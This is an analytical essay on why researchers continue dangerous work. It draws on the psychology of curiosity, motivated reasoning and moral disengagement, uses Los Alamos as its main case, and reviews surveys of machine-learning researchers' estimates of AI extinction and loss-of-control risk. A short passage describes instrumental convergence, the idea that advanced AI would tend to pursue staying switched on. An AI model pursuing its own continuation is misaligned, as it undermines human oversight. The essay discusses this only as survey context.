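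The experiments involved little danger. Lau's team set the shock for each person at a level that was uncomfortable but not painful, and nobody received one. Most participants had expected a shock (89 per cent of those asked rated their expectation at 3 or more out of 5), but they also knew that they were in a university laboratory, where a researcher had shown them the shock in advance and was unlikely to injure them.

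The participants also risked only their own comfort. Most people think they are entitled to accept a shock to get an answer, but few think they are entitled to give one to a stranger. The pen and magic-trick studies did not test this. An experimenter could do so by wiring the pen to shock somebody else, and I would expect far fewer clicks. Delay, however, may weaken caution, because harm that will come years later, through decisions by generals and politicians, is easier to ignore than a shock at the end of the hour.

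The reward was small too. The secret of a card trick has no practical use, and participants had spent less than a minute on it, whereas the physicists at Los Alamos had spent years on a problem at the centre of their field. Both the attraction and the danger are far greater in weapons research, so we can't infer from these experiments whether curiosity or caution would prevail there. The experiments do show that people will accept a small risk they understand to satisfy their curiosity, even when the answer has no practical benefit.

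### What biologists give up for research

None of those experiments measured how much scientists value their own work, but salaries offer one way to estimate this. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, Stern (2004) examined whether biologists accept lower pay for jobs that let them take part in science.

Comparing salaries across biologists would mislead, because the ablest tend to receive offers with both higher pay and more scientific freedom. Stern therefore compared different offers to the same person. According to *Scientific workforce*, a set of lecture slides by Williams (2015), the main sample consisted of 164 job offers to 66 biologists finishing their first postdoctoral post. Stern asked whether each employer allowed them to publish, how strongly it rewarded publication and whether they could continue their current research. The more scientific offers came with lower salaries,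 even when he left out academic jobs, but this pattern appeared only when he compared offers to the same person.

The lower salary may understate how much biologists value science. An employer that lets its scientists do science may gain from it, for instance because they become more productive, and may share that gain with them as higher pay. In Williams's model, the effect on pay is proportional to φβ − α, where β is the employer's gain, φ is the share passed on to the scientist and α is the value the scientist places on doing science. A negative result means that α is larger than φβ, and the discount reflects only the part of α that the shared gain doesn't offset.

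That taste includes motives other than curiosity. Biologists may want to publish for recognition, which Alice Lam would call "ribbon", or to help them get their next job, and Williams mentions both possibilities. Valuing permission to continue a current project is closer to curiosity, but biologists might also value it because of the work they have already put in.

Still, Stern's result bears on restraint whatever the exact motive. Not publishing is one form of restraint, and biologists seem to accept lower pay for jobs that let them publish, so a scientist who keeps a dangerous result secret gives up something valuable. If scientists will take less money for work they like, a laboratory with a fascinating but dangerous problem may also be able to hire able people cheaply, though higher pay elsewhere might draw them away again. Stern did not study dangerous work, however, so we can't tell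 from his figures how much of their salary biologists would give up to avoid causing harm.

### Challenge, pay and patents

Sauermann and Cohen (2010), in *What Makes Them Tick?*, studied what scientists produce rather than what they earn. They used American government surveys of 1,707 scientists and engineers with doctorates who did research and development in private firms. In 2001, respondents rated the importance of seven job features from 1 to 4. Intellectual challenge came first, averaging 3.75, followed by independence at 3.56 and salary at 3.49. Contributing to society came last, at 3.25.

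In 2003 the same people reported how many American patent applications had named them as inventors in the previous five years. The average was 3.66, though 40 per cent had none. Sauermann and Cohen combined the ratings for challenge and independence into a measure of intrinsic motivation. People who scored one standard deviation higher on it, a gap of less than half a point, had 19 per cent more applications. The figure for salary was 15.9 per cent. When the researchers compared people within the same firm, the link with salary became much weaker, while the link with challenge and independence changed little.

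Longer hours did not explain the difference. Sauermann and Cohen think motives mainly affect how people use their time, such as which problems they choose and how hard they think about them. Researchers who love a challenge may therefore influence what a laboratory works on, as well as how much it gets done.

People may also come to enjoy a challenge because they have just filed several patents. The order of events doesn't rule this out, since much of the five-year period came before the 2001 survey. But 77 per cent gave challenge the same rating in both years, and the researchers found no sign that patenting had changed people's motives.

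Wanting to contribute to society had no significant link with the number of patents. This does not show that productive scientists care less about the effects of their work, because the survey covered doing good but not harm, and a patent count includes both useful and dangerous inventions. If anything, people who cared more about intellectual challenge also tended to care more about contributing to society, with a correlation of 0.32. They were not just rating everything highly, since the correlation between challenge and salary was almost zero.

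## How does wanting to continue become a reason to continue?

Robert Wilson described the decision to finish the atomic bomb as logical in one interview and as a rationalization in another. He may have been right both times, because people can reason carefully from evidence they have selected or weighed to favour the conclusion they want. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning.

### From a wish to a conclusion

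In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, the psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990) reviewed several decades of experiments on how motives affect reasoning. She distinguishes wanting an accurate answer from wanting a particular one. A researcher deciding whether to continue a risky project probably has both motives, since he wants to avoid causing a disaster but also wants to keep going.

Kunda suggests that a wish may affect reasoning simply by determining which question people ask themselves. A biologist who hopes to continue asks "Is this safe enough?" rather than "Is this too dangerous?", and people tend to look for facts that fit their question. In one experiment she describes, participants read about someone's behaviour and several days later judged whether that person suited a particular job. They recalled more extraverted behaviour if the job called for an extravert, and more introverted behaviour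 if it called for an introvert. They had nothing to gain from either answer, so the question alone biased what they remembered.

What people want also affects which memories come to mind. Kunda and two colleagues led some people to believe that introversion was desirable and others that extraversion was. The first group recalled more memories of behaving like introverts, and in a second study they recalled them faster. A physicist who wants to continue may likewise remember three successful safety checks before the one that nearly failed. All four memories are true, but if he stops after three, he will feel safer than he should.

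People then hold welcome arguments to a lower standard. In a 1979 experiment by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper, supporters and opponents of capital punishment read two studies, one finding that it deterred crime and the other that it did not. Each side was more critical of the methods of the study it disliked, objecting, for instance, that the sample was too small. The objections were sensible, but people applied them unevenly, and the two sides ended up further apart than before.

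That result doesn't prove that wishes were responsible, because it is reasonable to be more suspicious of a study that contradicts what you already believe. Kunda tried to separate the effect of wishes from that of prior beliefs with an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. Men showed no such difference, though they had presumably heard the same things about caffeine. Among women, the difference appeared only when the article described the danger as serious.

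Finally, the conclusion feels impartial. The researcher has considered the evidence and answered objections by standards that a colleague would accept, and he doesn't notice what he left out. Kunda calls this an "illusion of objectivity", and it explains why good intentions don't help much. In a later experiment on capital punishment, telling people to be objective and unbiased made no difference, but the bias disappeared when they were asked to consider how they would have judged the same study if it had found the opposite.

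People can believe what they want to, Kunda writes, "only to the extent that reason permits", because they need a justification that would persuade a neutral observer. Extraverts who learned that introversion was an advantage described themselves as less extraverted, but still as extraverts. Clear enough evidence of danger should therefore stop even an enthusiastic researcher.

But evidence about a new technology is seldom that clear. Kunda reports that people rate themselves above average more readily on vague traits, such as sensitivity, than on clearly defined ones, and "safe enough" is at least as vague as "sensitive". Scientists may also be unusually good at justifying what they want to do, since finding flaws in evidence is part of their job. This is a guess, because Kunda did not compare scientists with other people.

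Having to answer to other people can reduce the bias. In experiments by Philip Tetlock, people who expected to justify their judgements were less prone to several common errors, but only if they knew about this before they saw the evidence. A review board that a laboratory appoints after the results are in may therefore come too late. Kunda also suspected that high stakes can increase the bias of someone who already wants a particular answer, because he will put more effort into justifying it, though nobody had seriously tested this when she wrote.

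### Why doubt costs more later

The psychologist Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance helps explain why researchers find it harder to change their minds as a project goes on. As *A General Model of Dissonance Reduction* summarises it, people feel uncomfortable when two of their thoughts conflict, so they try to reduce the discomfort and they avoid information that would add to it. Festinger measured dissonance as the ratio of conflicting thoughts to supporting ones, weighted by importance.

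Suppose a chemist worries that her new compound could become a weapon, and this worry has a weight of 6. Her reasons for making the compound have a weight of 3, so the ratio of worry to reasons is 2. If she becomes convinced that the compound will also lead to a medicine, and this belief adds a weight of 3 to her reasons, the ratio falls to 1. She feels better, although the compound is as dangerous as before.

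If the chemist has doubts in her first week, she can drop the project and lose only a week. After six years, the same doubts would mean that she has wasted six years on something harmful and perhaps persuaded students to join her. She can't recover those years, but she can avoid that conclusion by deciding that the compound is less harmful than she feared. Kunda concludes from later experiments that people who have freely chosen to do something with foreseeable bad consequences change their attitudes this way to avoid seeing themselves as bad or foolish. A scientist who chose a dangerous project is therefore more likely to defend it than a technician whose employer assigned her to it.

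Kunda also cites two experiments in which people who had put a lot of work into preparing for a test, or expected to, thought they were more likely to have to take it. In one of them, they did not think other people in the same position were more likely to take it. The chemist might similarly accept that compounds like hers usually end up as weapons but believe that hers will not.

Dissonance may also be useful. In a commentary printed with *Rationalization is rational*, Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones argue that dissonance protects a commitment so that people can act effectively instead of wavering. That would help a laboratory in the last weeks before a test, whether or not the test should take place.

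These effects are often small in the laboratory. In *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*, Stafford (2020) calculated how far people's opinions had moved in the best-known experiments. In Festinger's 1959 study, people described a dull task as enjoyable and then rated it. The largest difference between groups was 1.4 points on an 11-point scale. In a 2010 experiment, people who wrongly believed they had chosen one holiday destination over another changed their ratings by less than a tenth of a point out of six.

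Nobody in these experiments had spent years on a project, so the effect over a career may be much larger. But as Stafford points out, an idea needs more than intuitive plausibility. In another commentary, the psychologists Audun Dahl and Talia Waltzer add that people rationalize mainly when choosing between options they like about equally. On this evidence, dissonance could lead a physicist who is already torn to continue, but it probably won't turn a horrified one into an enthusiast.

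### Switching off self-blame

Some people carry on even though they know that their work may do harm. The psychologist Albert Bandura used the term "moral disengagement" for the ways in which people avoid blaming themselves for conduct they would otherwise condemn. Bandura (1999), in *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities*, wrote mainly about soldiers, terrorists and officials, but most of his mechanisms have a counterpart in the story of the atomic bomb:

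| Mechanism | What people do | Example from the bomb project |
|---|---|---|
| Moral justification | Give the act a worthy purpose | Finishing the bomb so that the founders of the United Nations would know about it |
| Euphemistic labelling | Give it a harmless name | Calling the bomb "the gadget" |
| Advantageous comparison | Compare it with something worse | Weighing the bomb against the casualties of an invasion |
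| Displacement of responsibility | Leave the responsibility to those in authority | Letting the government decide how to use the bomb |
| Diffusion of responsibility | Share the responsibility among many | Making the plutonium at one site and designing the bomb at another |
| Disregard of consequences | Avoid thinking about the harm | Feynman working out what a bomb would do to New York only after the war |
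| Blaming the victims | Hold them responsible for their fate | Citing Japanese cruelty to prisoners in favour of using the bomb |

Bandura's remaining mechanism, dehumanization, means no longer seeing the victims as fully human. It fits research less well because scientists seldom know who the victims will be.

These examples do not show that anyone at Los Alamos was deceiving himself. An invasion of Japan would have cost many lives, and a scientist in a democracy has some reason to leave military decisions to the government. Bandura's categories describe how justifications relieve guilt, and a true justification can do that just as effectively as a false one.

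He distinguishes a sense of duty towards one's superiors from a sense of responsibility for the effects of one's work, and argues that the most effective functionaries have only the first. A researcher can therefore be conscientious about every measurement and still give no thought to what they are all for.

He also warns about comparing one's own weapon with an enemy's. People justify the weapon by how serious the threat is, but those who already favour the weapon are likely to overestimate the threat. For example, physicists who wanted to build a hydrogen bomb would have had a motive to think the Soviet Union was close to having one.

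### Fiery Cushman's defence

Cushman argues that people evolved to rationalize because it can help them as well as mislead them. In his account, much of our behaviour comes from instinct, habit and social norms, which reflect useful experience that we have never put into words. When people invent a reason that would have made their behaviour sensible, they can extract some of that experience and use it elsewhere.

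For example, someone who has never heard of venom jumps back from a snake by instinct. She explains the jump by deciding that snakes are dangerous, and then keeps her children away from them. Her belief did not cause the jump, but it is true and it helps her. Cushman calls this kind of explanation a "useful fiction".

Cushman's argument could apply to scientists too. A chemist may feel drawn to a problem because of her thousands of hours in the laboratory, and if she later works out why it looked promising, her reasons may well be good. She may also feel uneasy about an experiment, stop, and only later realise what was wrong with it.

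But while failed experiments have for years corrected this chemist's sense of which problems are promising, nothing similar has corrected her sense of whether a discovery will lead to a catastrophe. *Hard domains, biased rationalizations, and unanswered empirical questions* (2020) argues that rationalization is unlikely to serve people well in rare and costly decisions that give them little feedback, such as whom to marry. Whether to build a new kind of weapon is surely another such decision.

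The philosophers Jonathan Ellis and Eric Schwitzgebel object that Cushman has overlooked the most typical kind of rationalization. In their example, a cashier mistakenly gives Dana $20 in change instead of $1. She tells herself that he is a fool who shouldn't be selling newspapers, and that he sold her a damp one last week, so she keeps the money. She would have thought this plainly wrong if somebody else had done it.

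Dana found her excuses before she walked away, and without them she might have given the money back. *Antecedent rationalization* (2020) also argues that people often rationalize before they act. If so, rationalization can allow researchers to start building something dangerous, as well as comfort them after they have built it.

The philosopher Jason D'Cruz describes a scientist who sticks to a research programme that her colleagues think is unsound, telling herself that they can't understand such original ideas. If she half knows this is a story, an upcoming tenure decision may make her take the criticism seriously, but if she fully believes it, she may carry on until it ruins her career.

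Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argue that rationalization serves mainly to protect people's reputations, since people do less of it in private. They add that giving a reason in public commits a person to it, because others will think less of someone who ignores it later. This commitment could help restraint. When a laboratory director announces that she is building a weapon only to deter an enemy, her critics can hold her to that reason if the enemy gives up.

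In his response, Cushman accepts that people often rationalize before acting. He distinguishes "self-serving" rationalization, which protects people's image of themselves, from "self-benefitting" rationalization, which improves their thinking. He argues that experiments underestimate the self-benefitting kind because experimenters usually trick people into arbitrary choices that can't teach them anything. This criticism of the experiments is fair, but a researcher who wants to finish a dangerous project is much more like Dana than like the woman who jumped back from the snake.

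### Four tests

People who rationalize believe what they say, so asking them whether they mean it won't expose the rationalization. It can help to check instead whether the reason came before the choice, whether contrary evidence would change the choice, whether they accept the same argument from a rival, and whether they give up anything for it.

Lena, an invented researcher, has spent eight months building an AI system that finds security flaws in software. It has just started to work well when a colleague points out that criminals could use it. Lena answers that she should finish the system and publish it because it will help defenders repair the flaws first.

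Lena's original proposal is about finding flaws faster and does not mention defenders. She first mentioned them in an email two days after her colleague objected, which suggests that she thought of helping defenders as a reason after choosing the project. People don't write down all their reasons, though, so she may have had it in mind from the start. An earlier mention wouldn't settle the matter either, because Dana also had her reasons before she acted. Ideally we would know whether the reason came before the wish, but people rarely record when they began to want something.

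Her colleague then asks what evidence would make her stop. He needs to ask before the evidence arrives, because she could easily explain it away afterwards. Lena says she would stop if the people who maintain the software couldn't keep up with the repairs. The team sends them 40 flaws, and three months later they have fixed six. Lena objects that 40 is a small sample, which is true, but she might not have objected if they had fixed 34. She then argues that a rival company will build the same system anyway. This may also be true, but she has changed her reason without changing her decision, which Ellis and Schwitzgebel regard as typical of rationalization. Wilson and his colleagues at Los Alamos also kept working after the deadline their argument depended on.

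Lena does better when judging rivals. A year earlier, a competing laboratory gave the same justification for publishing a similar system, and Lena, who reviewed the paper, recommended publication. If she had called it reckless, she would have needed to identify a real difference between the two laboratories, such as better security at her own.

The last question is what Lena will give up. If she wants to help defenders, she should send them the flaws and delay her paper until they have caught up. She sends the flaws, which requires no sacrifice, but refuses to delay the paper because another group might publish first. The sacrifice has to be one that her reason requires. Her eight months of hard work don't count, since the effort could strengthen her belief in the project through cognitive dissonance.

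Lena probably does think her system will help defenders, as she thought the rival's would. But the other three answers suggest she would carry on even if it didn't. So her colleagues should not rely on her to stop if the argument fails, and someone with less to gain should decide when to publish.

Lena's motives don't make her argument false. Whether the system does more good than harm depends on how quickly people repair flaws and on what criminals can already do, and her motives affect neither. The six repairs out of 40 are evidence against publishing now, whatever her motives. Whether the most common arguments for going ahead are sound is a separate question. The people who apply these tests have wishes too. A colleague who wants to stop the project will easily notice what is missing from Lena's proposal, but may never look up her review of the rival's paper.

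People can also rationalize quitting. D'Cruz notes that they invent reasons for not acting as well as for acting. Suppose Lena's system had stopped improving and another company had offered her a higher salary. If she had then concluded that the work was too dangerous, we should ask the same four questions about her scruples.

Joseph Rotblat's decision to leave Los Alamos does well on three of these tests: he had held his reason for years, he changed course because of news about Germany, and leaving exposed him to suspicion. But we know this mostly from his own recollections.

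## How much danger do machine learning researchers see in their own field?

A researcher who sees no danger in a project has nothing to rationalize and no reason to hold back. So we need to know how many AI researchers think their work might be dangerous before we ask why they go ahead with it. The evidence comes mostly from surveys of people who publish on machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data.

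### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

The best-known of these is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace of the research organisation AI Impacts has led four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) first reported the 2023 survey. A journal article of the same title (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, October 2025) covered both the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

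Both surveys are now dated, because AI has changed a great deal since 2023. Grace ran the survey again in 2024 but doesn't seem to have published the results. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods described the new results as "coming soon" in October 2025 and still did in June 2026.

Grace and her colleagues selected researchers by where they had published, not by their views on risk. In 2022 they wrote to a random half of those who had published the year before at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and received 738 replies, a response rate of 17 per cent. In 2023 they added three more conferences and a journal, and wrote to every author whose address they could find. About 18,500 emails arrived and 2,778 people replied, or 15 per cent. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. After a trial showed that payment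 raised the response rate, the team offered everyone $50.

For the main question about danger, respondents had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point, meaning that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They then divided 100 per cent among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In 2022, 48 per cent of respondents put at least 10 per cent on the extremely bad outcome. In 2023, 38 per cent did, and the median answer was 5 per cent.

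Each person in 2023 also received one of three more direct questions, chosen at random. All three began "What probability do you put on" and concerned "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They differed in the cause they named and in whether they set a time limit:

| What the 2023 question asked about | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
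|---|---|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| "Future AI advances" causing extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16% | 47% |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing it | 661 | 10% | 19% | 51% |
| "Future AI advances" causing it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14% | 41% |

Respondents asked about extinction from losing control of AI gave a median probability of 10 per cent, while those asked about extinction from AI advances in general gave 5. These answers are inconsistent, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction and can't be more probable than all of them combined. Different people answered each version, so no one contradicted themselves, but the wording clearly affected the answers.

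In 2023, 68 per cent of respondents thought good outcomes from AI were more likely than bad ones. Even so, almost half of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance.

### Why 5 per cent and "nearly half" can both be true

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounts that headlines in January 2024 reported that researchers saw a 5 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity. Others quote the mean, or the share of respondents who gave at least 10 per cent. These figures all come from the same answers but can leave very different impressions.

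Suppose nine researchers put the risk at 0, 1, 1, 3, 5, 10, 10, 20 and 40 per cent. The median, or middle answer, is 5 per cent, and the mean is 90 ÷ 9 = 10 per cent. Four of the nine, or 44 per cent, gave at least 10 per cent. A journalist could truthfully report that the typical researcher sees a 5 per cent risk, that the average estimate is 10 per cent, or that nearly half of researchers see a risk of 10 per cent or more.

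Suppose the most worried researcher changes her answer from 40 to 94. The mean rises from 10 to 16 per cent, but the median and the share answering at least 10 stay the same. If she keeps her answer at 40 and the two people who answered 10 say 9 instead, the share falls by half, to 22 per cent, while the mean drops only to 9.8 and the median doesn't change. So a few very worried people can raise the mean, and small changes near the threshold can shift the share sharply. The threshold effect matters because many people are likely to choose a round number like 10.

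Between 2022 and 2023, the share of researchers who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 per cent chance fell from 48 to 38 per cent. The mean probability fell from 14 to 9 per cent, but the median was 5 per cent in both years. The fall in the share is weak evidence that researchers had become much calmer, because the two direct questions about extinction that Grace asked in both years produced almost the same means.

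It also matters whether the threshold is "at least" or "more than" 10 per cent. In the example with nine researchers, four gave at least 10 per cent but only two gave more. Grace and colleagues say at one point that between 41 and 51 per cent of respondents gave extinction a chance greater than 10 per cent. That can't be right for the question about control, because if 51 per cent had answered more than 10, the median would have been above 10, which it wasn't. They must mean 10 per cent or more.

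The share is probably the most useful of the three for the question of restraint, because people hesitate when a risk exceeds what they will accept. But nobody asked the respondents how much risk they would accept. Someone who would accept a 10 per cent risk to cure most diseases has no more reason to stop than someone who thinks the risk is zero.

### The critics and Katja Grace's replies

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 survey questions and declined to answer them. He told Scientific American that many came from an "existential-risk perspective" and that some asked people to assume the existence of a machine that not every researcher expects. Grace replies in the AI Impacts FAQ that she asked about the danger in four ways and the median answer was always 5 or 10 per cent. Half the respondents also considered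 everyday risks, such as misinformation, before the survey mentioned extinction.

She could add that the three direct questions don't ask anyone to assume high-level machine intelligence, and that their mean answers were higher. But all four versions mention extinction, so we can't tell from the answers whether respondents would have thought of it themselves.

Karger and colleagues (2023) found a more troubling effect of framing. They asked college graduates for the risk of extinction from AI, and those who first saw examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, gave estimates nearly a million times lower than the rest. Grace doubts that this explains her own figures, because a researcher with a tiny number in mind would probably type 0 or 1, not 5. She also points out that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give numbers similar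 to or slightly higher than those of other researchers. These points make it unlikely that "5 per cent" was a slip, but they don't show which way of asking gives the better estimate.

Another common objection concerns non-response bias, the error that arises when people who answer a survey differ from those who don't. In 2023, 85 per cent of the researchers invited did not answer. Among those who did, 38 per cent gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 per cent chance. Among everyone invited, the share could be anywhere from about 6 per cent, if none of the non-respondents would have done the same, to about 91 per cent, if all of them would have. Neither extreme is plausible, but the response rate alone can't rule them out.

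Grace therefore relies on other evidence. In 2023, 95 per cent of people who answered at least one question reached the end, so few can have left because the questions annoyed them. Only about 10 per cent said they had been particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. People who had given the subject little or very little thought also gave a median of 5 per cent, which is good evidence that safety enthusiasts did not produce the headline figure.

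It is weaker evidence about sceptics who, like Dietterich, did not take the survey. Grace guesses from a tiny informal poll that people with such objections might make up around 10 per cent of non-respondents, and suspects that the real figure is lower. Even at 10 per cent, they would change the result little. If all of them would have given a probability below 10 per cent, and the other non-respondents resembled the people who replied, the share giving 10 per cent or more would fall from 38 to about 35 per cent.

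Her defence is also weaker for 2022. Only 73 per cent of that year's 738 respondents finished the survey, and 559 answered the question behind the 48 per cent figure.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, received the 2023 invitation and ignored it. She suspects that junior people, who get less email, are more likely to reply. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey of NeurIPS and ICML authors, offers some support for this. Its respondents had lower h-indexes (a measure of how much researchers publish and how often others cite them) than nonrespondents. They were also more likely to work at universities.

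Grace's team found that seniority made little difference to estimates of extremely bad outcomes, so a shortage of senior respondents may not have biased the figures much. A shortage of respondents from industry would be a bigger problem for a study of restraint, because companies train the most capable models.

Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it. He objects that it invites speculation about extinction "without specifying by which mechanism" it would happen. Grace answers that it is worth knowing whether most AI researchers consider extinction a real concern, because people have often assumed that nobody in the field does. She admits that she can't tell exactly what catastrophes respondents had in mind, and that some wrote about disasters other than extinction. The question about control does include a very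 general cause, and respondents gave it the highest probability, so it isn't obvious that a clearer mechanism would have produced lower estimates.

The last main objection is that researchers are poor forecasters. Dietterich doubts that most respondents carry out a careful risk analysis, and the survey's results also give reason to doubt their forecasts. When Grace's team asked for the year in which high-level machine intelligence would have a 50 per cent chance of existing, the answer was 17 years away. When they named future years and asked for probabilities instead, the 50 per cent point was 34 years away. In the combined 2023 forecast, machines also had an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but every occupation only by 2116. Grace and colleagues call this gap surprising, since an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks.

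Grace accepts that the forecasts are unreliable and says people should treat them as rough estimates. She argues that guessing is unavoidable, because a government choosing between rushing a technology and regulating it already relies on some guess about the harm. This is a reasonable defence of asking researchers for forecasts, but it doesn't make the forecasts more accurate.

The accuracy of researchers' forecasts hardly matters for the study of restraint, however, because researchers act on what they believe, true or not. Joseph Rotblat worked on the atomic bomb in 1944 because he feared a German bomb that did not exist. A poor forecasting record makes the survey weaker evidence about the danger from AI, but it is still evidence of how much danger researchers see.

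Some critics also distrust the survey because its funders, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, have a strong interest in existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. Grace replies that money for such work has been easy to find, so she had little reason to please anyone, and that much of the survey's funding went to respondents to reduce bias.

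### Agreeing that a risk deserves concern

A smaller survey shows that people can agree that catastrophe matters and still discount it. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people and received 111 replies. Most recipients had published at NeurIPS. Others were doctoral students, LinkedIn contacts, or members of a Cambridge fellowship on AI risk, who made up most of the safety researchers in the sample.

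Of those who replied, 77 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43 per cent agreed that people generally overstate such risks, and 42 per cent that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is too far away to worry about. Field defined AGI as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists.

Since 77 per cent of respondents agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43 per cent agreed that such risks are overstated, at least 20 per cent must have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, since a person can think a risk exaggerated and still worth some attention. But the overlap shows how little a respondent commits to by agreeing that researchers should be concerned. She can agree without changing anything about her own work.

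Safety researchers don't account for this majority, because they made up only about 9 per cent of the sample. Even if all of them agreed, so did about 75 per cent of the other respondents. The groups differed on whether catastrophic risks are overstated. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.6, academics 3.3 and people in industry 3.6. The industry figure comes from fewer than 20 people, so it is at most a hint that some people build AI because they don't believe in the danger.

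Field also found that the least worried people knew least about the arguments for worrying. Of the whole sample, 63 per cent had never heard of "instrumental convergence", or had only heard the name. This is the idea that advanced AI systems would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on, whatever their final goals. Field concludes that explaining such basic ideas better would help. It might, but lack of worry could also cause the lack of knowledge, since people who aren't worried have little reason to read the arguments. Kunda's work on motivated reasoning suggests that some may even prefer not to read them.

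### What researchers name when nobody suggests an answer

O'Donovan and colleagues (2025), at University College London, asked AI researchers in more than 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam describes how she and the team sorted 3,718 answers by hand.

| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
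| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effect on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control (whether AI follows human values and stays under control) | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Nothing | 1.4% |

Existential risk did not make the top ten. Adding worries about alignment and control and about human disempowerment (1.0 per cent) brings the total to at most about 8 per cent. Karanam answers the question in her title with "our survey suggests not".

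That conclusion goes further than the data, because an open question shows what comes to mind first, while a direct one shows what people think about a possibility once somebody raises it. A researcher might think that AI has a 5 per cent chance of causing human extinction and a 95 per cent chance of filling the internet with convincing lies. She may well name misinformation as her biggest worry, but she would still say 5 per cent if asked for the probability of extinction. O'Donovan's team would correctly count her among the people with everyday worries, and Grace's team would correctly count her among those who give extinction a substantial chance.

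The two surveys also agree more than their headlines suggest, because respondents in both put everyday harms first. When Grace's team asked how much concern eleven possible problems deserved, 86 per cent of respondents said that false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 79 per cent said the same about the manipulation of public opinion. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with badly set goals ranked only seventh for extreme concern.

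The open-ended question has its own weaknesses. According to AI Impacts, only 4 per cent of the people O'Donovan's team contacted responded, and the team apparently left out 20 per cent of the completed surveys. Sorting answers by hand also involves judgement. For example, one person whose answer was placed under "malicious use" worried about armed forces, and another whose answer was placed under "safety" wrote that AGI was approaching and "we are not ready".

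Still, we may learn more about restraint from the open answers than from the probabilities. A researcher who gives extinction a 5 per cent chance in a survey, but goes months without thinking about it, is unlikely to weigh it when she chooses a project. Richard Feynman said he never thought about what Germany's surrender meant for his work.

### The 59 safety leaders

People who work on these dangers for a living give much higher figures. In February 2026 the organisers of a summit on existential risk asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to publication, the median answer was 25 per cent and the mean 34 per cent, with a range of 5 to 95 per cent.

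This median is five times the usual one in Grace's 2023 survey, but that doesn't mean researchers had become five times as worried. The organisers had brought together leading figures in AI safety and related fields, who mostly chose their careers because they thought the risk was high. The question also covered extinction from any cause, including nuclear war and engineered diseases, and participants could decline to have their answers published. The 59 answers reflect the views of committed safety experts, not those of the typical author at a machine learning conference.

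Many of these researchers are trying to reduce the danger, so the more worried they are, the more reason they have to continue their work.

### From belief to conduct

A researcher who gives extinction a 5 per cent chance thinks it probably won't happen, and in 2023 only about one respondent in ten put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 25 per cent or more. These surveys and the rapid growth of AI therefore don't show that researchers in general expect a catastrophe but build the technology anyway.

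Many respondents may also do work that contributes little to the danger. Conference authors include people who apply machine learning to medical scans, people who prove theorems about small models, and a few who study safety. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 respondents help to train the most capable models, and that 380 of the 1,000 put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 per cent or more. Those 380 could include all of the 50 or none of them. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill us all by the end of the decade, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). He may be right about his colleagues, but the surveys' overall figures can't confirm it.

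Two other questions in Grace's survey come closest to measuring what researchers do. One was about alignment, the problem of getting advanced AI to do what people want and not just what they literally ask for. In 2023, 54 per cent of respondents called it a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems. This may be partly because more than half thought it was harder than other problems. So a researcher can recognise a danger and still think other work is a better use of her time.

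The other question asked what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make people most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35 per cent chose slower progress, 27 per cent the current speed and 38 per cent faster progress. Respondents had to assume that any change would affect every project equally, so they didn't need to worry about a rival overtaking them. Nearly two-thirds still did not choose slower progress, so fear of a competitor can't be the whole explanation for their answers.

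Opinion may have moved since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. The survey's question differs too much from the earlier one to measure how much views have changed. Researchers who want the whole field to slow down are also not necessarily willing to stop first.

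No published survey appears to have asked the same AI researchers both how dangerous they think their work is and why they do it. Alice Lam asked scientists about their motives, as did Henry Sauermann and Wesley Cohen, but neither study asked about danger. Grace, Field and O'Donovan's team asked about danger, but their published results do not link those views to motives.

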